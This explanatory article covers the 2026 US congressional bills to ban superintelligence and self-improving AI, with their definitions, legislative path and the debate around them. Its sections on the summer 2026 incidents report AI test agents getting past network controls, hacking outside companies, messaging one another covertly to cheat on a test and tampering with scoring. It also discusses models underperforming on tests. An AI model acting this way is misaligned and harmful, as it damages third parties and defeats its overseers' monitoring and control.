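# The 2026 proposals in the US Congress to ban superintelligence and self-improving AI

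## The proposals and the events behind them

In the autumn of 2026, members of the US Congress proposed to outlaw artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and AI that improves itself without human involvement. None of their three proposals has become law. The broadest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the Sanders–Casar bill), which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on September 23 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a Human Control Over AI Act (the Khanna bill), whose summary reached the press on September 28. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, or RSI (the narrow RSI bill).

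The proposals differ in what they would ban and for how long. Only the Sanders–Casar bill includes a permanent ban, which would apply to superintelligence. The bill would also pause the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator has written safety rules, according to the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Khanna's bill would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, according to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. Casar also attached a condition to his narrow bill. In an interview cited by the magazine Reason, he spoke of restraining RSI "until we have better control on the situation".

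### What the terms mean

A superintelligent system would outdo people at most kinds of mental work, from proving theorems to running a company. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described superintelligence as a step beyond artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would equal human reasoning, and treated both as theoretical. But on the day Sanders announced his plans, OpenAI released a model, Astra, that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

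When Sanders explained the idea on social media that day, he added a second element, describing an "artificial mind smarter than any human" that could also operate on its own, beyond human control. A system might have either property without the other.

In the week the bill came out, President Donald Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reported. This usage is bound to confuse people, because it would make a ban on superintelligence a ban on all AI, including ordinary chatbots. The sponsors don't use the word that way, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

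Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI designs or builds better AI, which then does the same. Suppose a company has its current model write the training code for the next one, run small experiments and keep whatever changes help. The next model is a somewhat better programmer, so when the company gives it the same job, it finds improvements that its predecessor missed, and the model after that is better still. Engineers may choose the experiments and approve each new model, or they may only watch, or they may not be involved at all.

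The speed of recursive self-improvement (RSI) depends on whether each round makes the next one quicker. If the first new model takes six months to build and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds 24 months, however many models are built. If improvements get harder to find, or the experiments need more computing time than the company has, the intervals lengthen and the loop looks like ordinary technical progress. This arithmetic is only an illustration, but it shows why people who agree on what RSI is can disagree widely about how much it matters.

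The largest AI companies increasingly use their own systems to run experiments, write code and drive research, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in a blog post that AI will soon be able to advance itself without human involvement.

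Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable models. Whitesides's office pointed out that the public does not always see their best systems. A company can run a self-improvement loop entirely on models it has never released, so a law that covered only products on sale would miss much of what worries the sponsors.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, matters for deciding which models a law should cover. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

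That falls just under the threshold in S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill. According to Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, S. 2938 counts a system as advanced if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Congress could approve a different definition later. S. 2938 also defined artificial superintelligence, so Sanders and Casar were not the first to use the term in legislation. Their bill also uses a compute threshold to identify the advanced systems that the pause would cover. Such a threshold is practical because a company can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do. But as training methods improve, developers can build more capable models with the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated.

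### From announcement to introduction

Some Republicans also took an interest in self-improving AI. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to the Trump administration about AI that improves itself without human intervention and asked agencies to factor that risk into any voluntary testing of leading models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (June 5, 2026). Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced his Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act with Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. The bill would track how capable frontier systems are becoming at AI research but would not prohibit anything.

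In the weeks before Sanders and Casar announced their proposal, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Sanders's office.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on Thursday, September 3, but had not yet introduced it. Sanders's office called the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios noted the same day that the full text was not out. Only a short summary was available, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Several outlets, including the Washington Examiner in *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk, wrongly reported that the bill was introduced that day. For the next twenty days, critics and supporters were arguing about the summary, without the exact wording of the prohibitions or the penalties.

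Pressure on Congress grew in between. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. On September 15, Sanders spoke at a conference on AI legislation in Washington.

The two men introduced the full bill on Wednesday, September 23. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), a wire story from that morning, described them as "introducing" it, this time correctly. The bill calls the cabinet-level agency from the September 3 announcement the Department of Artificial Intelligence. That afternoon, Roll Call described the proposal as still unnumbered. The Senate version became S. 5493 and the House version H.R. 10538. Sanders's office once reversed the bill's name to "Artificial Superintelligence Ban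 Act", and some later coverage shortened it to "Ban Superintelligence Act".

Six weeks before the midterm elections, Sanders was thinking about the campaign as well as the Senate. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) in Semafor. Semafor also reported that Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, made the case in the media for a ban and for a tax on AI to pay for a jobs program while House Democrats were still in the minority.

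The next proposal was Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act. CNBC, which got the first look at a summary, reported on Monday, September 28, that he planned to introduce it. The ban would cover models that recursively self-improve, as well as models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Khanna said he had drawn on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests what AI models can do. Stan, writing for The Next Web the next day, had not seen the bill. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also said the bill was yet to be introduced and described the ban as temporary. The details available at the end of September therefore came from Khanna's summary, which is a weaker guide to what a court would enforce than the text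 of S. 5493.

Congress was not expected to act quickly on these proposals. The Senate was entering its last week before the midterms, and the only AI measure that Congress might plausibly have passed by then was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### The election and the call to ban RSI

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3 and will take over in January. Within days of the vote, lawmakers and aides were describing plans for many AI bills, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Most of the plans concerned electricity prices, independent testing of models and companies' liability for harm, which are much milder measures than a ban. Technology shares still fell sharply on November 5, partly because investors feared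 that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted that the industry's spending would pay off.

Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress from Arizona, wrote that the party's agenda "on day one" should include a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Wilkins (2026) in the Futurism article *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Wilkins named Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, alongside Casar and Sanders, as pushing the bill, and called it a draft, although its sponsors had introduced it seven weeks earlier.

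Casar's own attention had moved to self-improving AI. On November 5 METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in AI research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. Del Schlangen describes both events in Reason without claiming that the estimate prompted the post, though the timing makes that likely.

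In an interview on the podcast *Machine Gods*, released on November 11, Casar said that a narrow bill banning recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be a "really important priority" in the new Congress and might even win some Republican votes. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Sanders–Casar bill. As Schlangen observes, that bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The bill bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Somebody drafting a narrow RSI bill could reuse that wording or write a new definition, and the two choices might produce quite different laws. As of Schlangen's article of November 19, the narrow bill was planned for the next Congress.

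### How a bill passes, and when it lapses

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill by doing little more than filing its text. House bills are labeled H.R. and Senate bills S., and each chamber numbers its bills in order over a two-year Congress. H.R. 10538 was one of more than ten thousand House bills introduced since January 2025. Only a few hundred bills become law in a typical Congress, so a bill's number shows only that it was introduced. Sponsors often file the same measure in both chambers, as Sanders and Casar did, so that both can start work on it.

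The next step is referral to the committees that handle the bill's subjects. A committee can hold hearings, amend the text and send it to the full chamber, but it usually lets the bill sit. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) entry shows a typical case, an unrelated AI bill that a House member introduced in September 2025. Its last listed action was a referral to twelve committees that December, the second of seven steps to becoming law. A bill that creates a Cabinet department, sets prison terms and directs foreign policy would probably go to a similar number of committees.

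If a committee releases a bill, the full House and Senate must pass it and settle any differences between their versions before it goes to the president. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Lawmakers can also attach AI provisions to one of the routine bills that Congress has to pass every year, an option that Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, mentioned to Reuters. A president may hesitate to veto those bills.

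The current bills have little time left to become law. The 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. Sanders and Casar introduced theirs with about fourteen weeks left, an election during that period, and Republicans in control of the committees. If the bills lapse, they will have to be reintroduced in the 120th Congress, where they will get new numbers, need new cosponsors and go through the legislative process from the beginning.

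They will also be free to change it. Lawyers and critics have been able to examine S. 5493, but the version that gets a hearing in 2027 may define its terms differently or drop whole parts. Control of the committees will at least let Democrats decide which bills get hearings and compel industry leaders to testify. In the week of the election, Casar was already asking for AI executives to appear under oath.

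## Why the sponsors want a ban

Sanders and Casar have made their case in press releases, letters and interviews. Put together, it is an argument with four premises:

1. The companies that build the most capable AI admit that they do not fully understand it.
2. Their systems have already acted outside the limits that people set for them.
3. More capable systems would be harder to stop.
4. The companies will not stop by themselves.

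The sponsors therefore argue that the law must stop AI companies from building superintelligence and self-improving AI. The companies have documented in some detail the incidents behind this argument. It is less clear that the incidents call for a permanent ban rather than strict security rules.

### What the developers admit

When Sanders announced the bill, he said that the heads of the big AI companies openly admit that they don't fully understand what they build and are losing control of it, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. His best evidence was a warning he had quoted a few weeks earlier, in an August 10 letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Sanders, 2026). In it, top scientists at those companies saw a "real risk" that AI would advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and called for an international mechanism for pausing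 development. The scientists were warning about what might happen, but Sanders's summary makes it sound as if it has already happened.

The companies' technical writing supports the part of the sponsors' argument about understanding. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February, it explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

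Not fully understanding AI systems is a reason to ban them only if they might do serious damage that nobody can prevent or undo. Anesthetists, for example, used drugs for more than a century without a settled account of how they worked. To show that AI might do such damage, the sponsors rely heavily on the events of last summer.

### The incidents of summer 2026

AI companies routinely test whether a new model could carry out cyberattacks. They usually run these tests on isolated computers and reduce the normal safeguards to see everything the model can do. In July, models in one such test got around the controls that kept them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Most of the activity came from a research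 model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, running as many separate agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer). OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but they found ways to leave one another messages and began to share discoveries and divide up the work.

The agents were cheating on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents searched other companies' computers for the answers, and many kept going for days after they had the right answer because they reasoned as if the grading were stricter than it was. The break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents did not take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

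Sanders's office gave a more frightening account, with over 1,000 agents, tens of thousands of secret messages and quotations such as "We should obey collective". It also said that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. If anything, that is generous to OpenAI, because one of its teams had noticed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI apparently didn't know that its agents had hacked an outside company until after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on July 20.

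OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to real systems. The six runs affected three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment. The models mostly treated the real computers as part of the exercise.

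In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the target as real but continued. Another model, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model broke into one company's application but stopped after identifying the company as real.

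The next case, on August 5, involved Meta. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. Two days later Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the incident. She questioned Meta's containment and monitoring, and how the company decides to reduce a model's guardrails for testing (Blunt Rochester, 2026).

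AI systems have acted outside their limits, though the sponsors' phrase "escaping human control" describes OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt by its models to leave the test environment, which had an open internet connection. Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a low rate, but companies run these tests many thousands of times, and a single run can harm a business that doesn't know about the test.

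### Poor security or dangerous AI?

A critic can fairly blame these events on careless engineering, since none of them required a superintelligence. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to the tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic's models got into real systems by basic means, such as weak passwords. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend.

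A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a less reassuring explanation, blaming weak operational security and two alignment problems. The models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them keep treating the targets as simulated, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. By then the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported a fourth case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test. The testers had granted internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration can't explain that case. OpenAI also concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

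If poor security caused the incidents, Congress could respond by requiring better security. On the day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. Voluntary guidelines seem inadequate after a summer in which well-funded companies neglected precautions they already knew about. But Congress could make such standards binding without banning superintelligence. The incidents are a good argument for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, but a weaker one for its permanent prohibition.

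### Would stronger systems be harder to stop?

The sponsors' argument from a hacking incident to a ban on superintelligence depends on showing that AI gets harder to control as it gets more capable. Sanders relied on this idea when he asked whether anyone wants a system that "could act independently of human control" once it is smarter than people (Associated Press, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

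Some of OpenAI's findings support him. Its more capable models cheat in more complicated ways, and some agents turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort on a problem. OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, to have comparable abilities soon.

But a model that can evade control won't necessarily try to, and training affects how likely it is to try. Anthropic tested this by deliberately training a model comparable to its Opus line on 80 flawed exercises, many of which a model could pass by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its confinement, attacked outside systems and interfered with the scoring of its own work. The same model without the bad training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. In the real incidents, too, the newest of the three models was the only one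 that stopped, although Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

This counts against the sponsors' case, since it suggests that a more capable model can also behave better, but it doesn't show that companies will train their models well. By spring, Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. When it froze changes for about a month in April, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the exercises in use. Such mistakes also matter more as models improve, because a strong model with a habit of cheating may break into another company, where a weak one would just fail its test.

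Nobody has experience controlling a superintelligence, so the sponsors are extrapolating, and so is anyone who feels sure that safeguards will keep up. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defense against other models. That might work, but only if the defending models are trustworthy.

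### The promises to pause

The sponsors accuse the companies of breaking their promises to stop. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safety procedures. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the promise had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but Anthropic later widened it to cases where a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Sanders quoted it in his August letter, and his office quoted it again in September, without mentioning that Anthropic had withdrawn it.

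Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. This is a collective action problem, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, while the public gains little safety because the rivals carry on. Each company can reason this way, so none pauses, even if all would prefer a general slowdown. The old promise had another flaw, which Williams and Freund also describe. A company that may have to stop when its model crosses a danger threshold has a reason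 not to declare the threshold crossed.

Meta's promise has become vaguer. Meta (2025) said that it would "stop development" of any model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the danger. A model reached that threshold only if it would enable a potentially catastrophic attack in a way that nothing else could. Meta revised the policy in April 2026, and the matching sentence in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* refers to a table of measures instead of saying "stop development". Meta still says that it would develop or deploy a model that contributes substantially to such an attack only once safeguards are in place. The revised version also covers loss of control, which the 2025 version did not.

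Since 2025, OpenAI's policy has required safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability while the company is still developing it, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Sanders's letter quotes the company's promise to "halt further development" until strong safeguards exist. A critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond if a model reached that level.

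On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. It slowed work on Astra and, around that time, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The sponsors therefore overstated their case on September 3 when they claimed that none of these companies had taken "meaningful steps" to honor their words.

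OpenAI released Astra that same day, 27 days after its warning. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's pause a positive sign. But according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), market pressure would help decide how long such efforts lasted, and there was no guarantee that OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI. In August, Casar and dozens of other lawmakers had demanded information about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said the executives failed to answer most of his questions.

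The two sides are closer than this quarrel suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said around the time of the announcement that the company had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". If companies say they can slow down only if everyone else does, they have more or less conceded that somebody else must make them. Williams and Freund draw the same conclusion and argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be pushing harder for regulation.

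### Why the ban would be permanent

A rule that binds every company would address the collective action problem, but it could be a temporary pause, a licensing system or a limit on the pace of development. Worries about control justify waiting until someone can demonstrate control, but they don't explain why a prohibition should continue after that. The four premises support Khanna's temporary ban, and the condition Casar attached to his narrow RSI bill, better than they support a permanent ban.

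Supporting a permanent ban requires a further belief, either that no one could ever prove that a system smarter than people is under control, or that no company should have such a system, however safe it is. Sanders seems to believe both. He objects to seeing humanity's future "left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", so a superintelligence owned by one of the largest AI companies would presumably worry him even if it were obedient. In June he introduced a separate bill for a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on those companies' stock.

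### Hypothetical harms and lost benefits

Some critics think the bill puts hypothetical dangers ahead of harms that people suffer now. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), makes a related complaint in ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), that the benefits of AI are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". This criticism is fair for some of the sponsors' examples. Sanders, for instance, cited a study in *Science* when he wrote in August that AI had created new viruses, but he himself added the possibility of a bioweapon that kills tens of millions of people.

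The companies that the agents hacked were real, though, and Sanders has also warned about more immediate harms. According to The Independent, he expects massive job losses. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, thinks catastrophic risks are the ones being neglected. *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, says the industry's limited research on societal harm concentrates on moderate, short-term problems such as privacy, and that virtually nobody is working on catastrophic risks. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the alignment research that OpenAI and Anthropic described in August. Still, a speculative risk can be worth acting on, particularly if the first clear proof of it would be a disaster.

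Castro also objects that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI, which he argues could speed up medical and scientific discovery, raise productivity and lower prices. He thinks safety research should proceed alongside development, and he expects China to benefit if the United States stops. He was responding to the September 3 announcement, and called the proposal a "sweeping ban on future advances".

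Casar replies to this kind of criticism that the bill does not pause all AI. The summary by Sanders and Casar limits the pause to "advanced AI development", so a hospital could keep using the software it already has. This only partly addresses Castro's criticism, since the hoped-for medical breakthroughs would come from systems more capable than today's. A two-year pause might delay such a breakthrough by about two years, while a permanent ban would rule out any discovery that only a superintelligence could make.

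Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much it would lower the chance of a catastrophe, how bad the catastrophe would be, and how much good the pause would delay. A pause that cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worthwhile if the catastrophe would do more than 100 times as much harm as the delay. The sponsors are convinced that the danger is great enough to justify a pause, and Castro doubts it, but neither side quantified the danger in its September 3 statements.

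## What would count as superintelligence

The drawbacks and benefits of a permanent ban depend on which systems it covers. The Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw any system that meets either of its two definitions of artificial superintelligence. The first covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). The second covers systems capable enough to "plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

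Because meeting either definition is enough, a system could be illegal without being dangerous. One that ran on an isolated computer and obeyed every instruction would still be illegal once it outperformed people in enough fields. Sanders described something much narrower on social media, a mind both smarter than people and beyond their control. A system could also qualify as dangerous while being mediocre at most things. For example, an AI that could design a deadly virus and run the laboratory equipment to make it might be bad at law or poetry.

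### How the wording changed in September

The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence by abilities that "match or exceed" those of people in "a broad range" of mental work. Their definition covered any system that already has such abilities, as well as any that "can easily be modified" to gain them. The version Stan describes differs in three places.

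The most important word in the September 3 summary is "match". A system as good as a person at everything would match human performance without exceeding it, so the wording would have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a form of superintelligence. If the summary had been law, Greg Brockman's remark that OpenAI's Astra might count as AGI could have been evidence against the company.

"A broad range" also covers more systems than "most" does. If people do a hundred kinds of mental work, a system that equals them at twenty varied kinds arguably does so across a broad range, but not at most of the hundred.

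The phrase "can easily be modified" deals with an obvious way around the ban. Developers routinely change what a model can do after its main training. They connect it to search engines and other software, give it more time to work on a problem, or train it further on a few thousand examples. Without the phrase, a company could train a model to do badly in some fields, stay below the limit, and undo that training later. Neither Stan's nor Cappelletti's description of the definition mentions modification, and if the sponsors dropped the phrase, they made the ban easier to evade.

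Press descriptions are only a rough guide to whether the bill's definition includes a word like "match". Cappelletti wrote that the bill covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Roll Call also used "exceeds". But a September 3 statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence", while that day's summary used "match or exceed". Someone who read only the statement would have expected human-level AI to stay legal.

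Even a ban limited to systems that exceed people might soon cover human-level AI. Suppose a program reasons only as well as a good lawyer but reads a thousand pages a minute and runs around the clock. If speed is part of cognitive performance, as most employers would think, the program exceeds the lawyer.

### Applying both versions to one model

A hypothetical model from late 2026 beats experts in mathematics and programming but does badly at several things most adults can do. The ratings below are invented.

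| Field | Compared with an ordinary adult | Compared with a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Better | Better |
| Programming | Better | Better |
| Legal research | Better | Equal |
| Medical diagnosis | Better | Equal |
| Translation | Better | Equal |
| Essay writing | Better | Worse |
| Running a project for a year | Worse | Worse |
| Teaching small children | Worse | Worse |
| Negotiating in person | Worse | Worse |
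| Planning a house repair | Worse | Worse |

The September 3 wording would probably cover this model, because it matches or exceeds specialists in five fields that are varied enough to count as a broad range. It matches or exceeds ordinary adults in six fields.

Under the later version, the model counts as a superintelligence when compared with ordinary adults, whom it exceeds in six of the ten fields, but not when compared with specialists, whom it exceeds in only two.

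A model needs only modest skill to outperform ordinary adults at diagnosing a rare disease or translating Japanese, because most adults can't do either. A court that compared models with ordinary adults might therefore find that many chatbots now on sale are illegal superintelligences, which is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurances that the bill leaves ordinary AI alone. Comparing models with specialists fits the sponsors' stated purpose better.

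A model that falls outside the definition could still be illegal, because the bill separately bans precursor traits. These are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Any doubt about what counts as superintelligence therefore also makes it unclear which traits could lead to it.

### Who chooses the fields and the people?

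The ten fields in the table are arbitrary. Suppose a regulator divides mathematics into five branches and programming into five kinds, and leaves the other eight fields as they are. There are now 18 fields, and the model exceeds specialists in ten of them, so it counts as a superintelligence even though it hasn't changed. A regulator could also weight each field by the number of people who work in it. Teaching would then count for a lot and mathematics for very little, since few people prove theorems for a living.

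In their summary, Sanders and Casar don't name anyone to decide what counts as superintelligence. The natural candidate is the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would have an advisory board of experts. But setting up the department would take time, and if the ban took effect first, companies would have to guess what it covered.

The department's choice might not be final either. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts may not defer to an agency's reading of a law just because the law is ambiguous. Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term, and a revised bill could do this in one sentence. Otherwise judges would decide what "most domains" means, perhaps in a criminal case where the defendant also argues that the law is too vague to enforce.

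Which people to compare an AI with is just as open. Sanders has spoken of a mind "smarter than any human", but no single human is an expert in everything. A leading mathematician is usually no better than an ordinary adult at medical diagnosis. The model in the table equals or beats specialists in five fields, which probably no living person can do, but loses to specialists in the other five. Sanders's phrase could be read to mean that this model is already smarter than any human, or that it would have to beat the best person in each field. An even higher standard would compare it with large groups, such as a research laboratory or a government department, since people do their hardest thinking together.

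Philosophers have usually set a high threshold for superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to popularize the term, describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Few people would call the model in the table superintelligent by that definition. The bill's reported wording omits both "greatly" and "virtually all", so it would cover systems that fall well short of Bostrom's definition.

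In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more exact scale, which compares AI with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system performs at least as well as 50% of them, an "expert" system at least as well as 90%, and a "virtuoso" system at least as well as 99%. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Congress could use these levels to ban, for example, any system that reaches virtuoso level in 90% of the fields on a published list. This would establish which people AI is compared with, but someone would still have to write the list and the tests.

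### Could a test settle it?

Even if the department had chosen the fields and the people, it would still need a way to measure performance. Critics of AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) doubt that scores show how capable a system is. *What is AI superintelligence?*, an explainer from the Australian research center ADM+S, gives the example of DALL-E, an early image generator. DALL-E could count as a virtuoso because it made pictures that 99% of people couldn't draw, or as a beginner because it made mistakes that no person would, such as mutant hands. Both judgments were reasonable, since the first was based on the pictures' best features and the second on their worst. Later image generators make fewer of these mistakes, but the same problem arises with any system whose abilities are uneven.

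Exams also can't measure how far a system exceeds the people who wrote the questions and answers. A perfect score shows only that it knows what they know. Mathematics is an exception, because people can check a proof they couldn't have found. Nobody can check a 20-year economic strategy that way, and the system would be obsolete before the results were known.

A ban would also reverse developers' incentives. Developers now want high scores because they attract customers and investors. If a high score could lead to prison, developers would want their models to do badly, and a model that detected the test might underperform without being told to. Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. If the break-in at Hugging Face had raised the OpenAI agents' scores, those scores would have measured hacking rather than the skill being tested.

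The most serious difficulty is that the bill would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence, but a test can only examine a system that already exists. A company might finish training a model, run the department's test in good faith and discover that it had already committed a crime. To avoid this, it would have to predict the model's abilities before training it. Training compute, which the bill uses for the pause, is a poor guide to whether a model will exceed people in 60% of fields or 40%.

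Defenders of the bill can reasonably reply that the law often relies on concepts nobody can measure exactly. In a monopoly case, a court has to define the market before it can decide whether a company dominates it, and the company naturally argues for a broad definition. Both sides bring in economists, the judge chooses, and over the years the decisions make later cases easier to predict. Courts could define the fields of human thought in the same way. Some cases would also be clear enough that a court wouldn't need to settle the exact percentage, such as a system that ran companies, made scientific discoveries and wrote better legal briefs than any lawyer.

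An uncertain limit may even help the sponsors, because it gives companies a reason to stay well below it. That is an advantage if the danger is as great as the sponsors believe, but companies would also abandon legal and useful projects.

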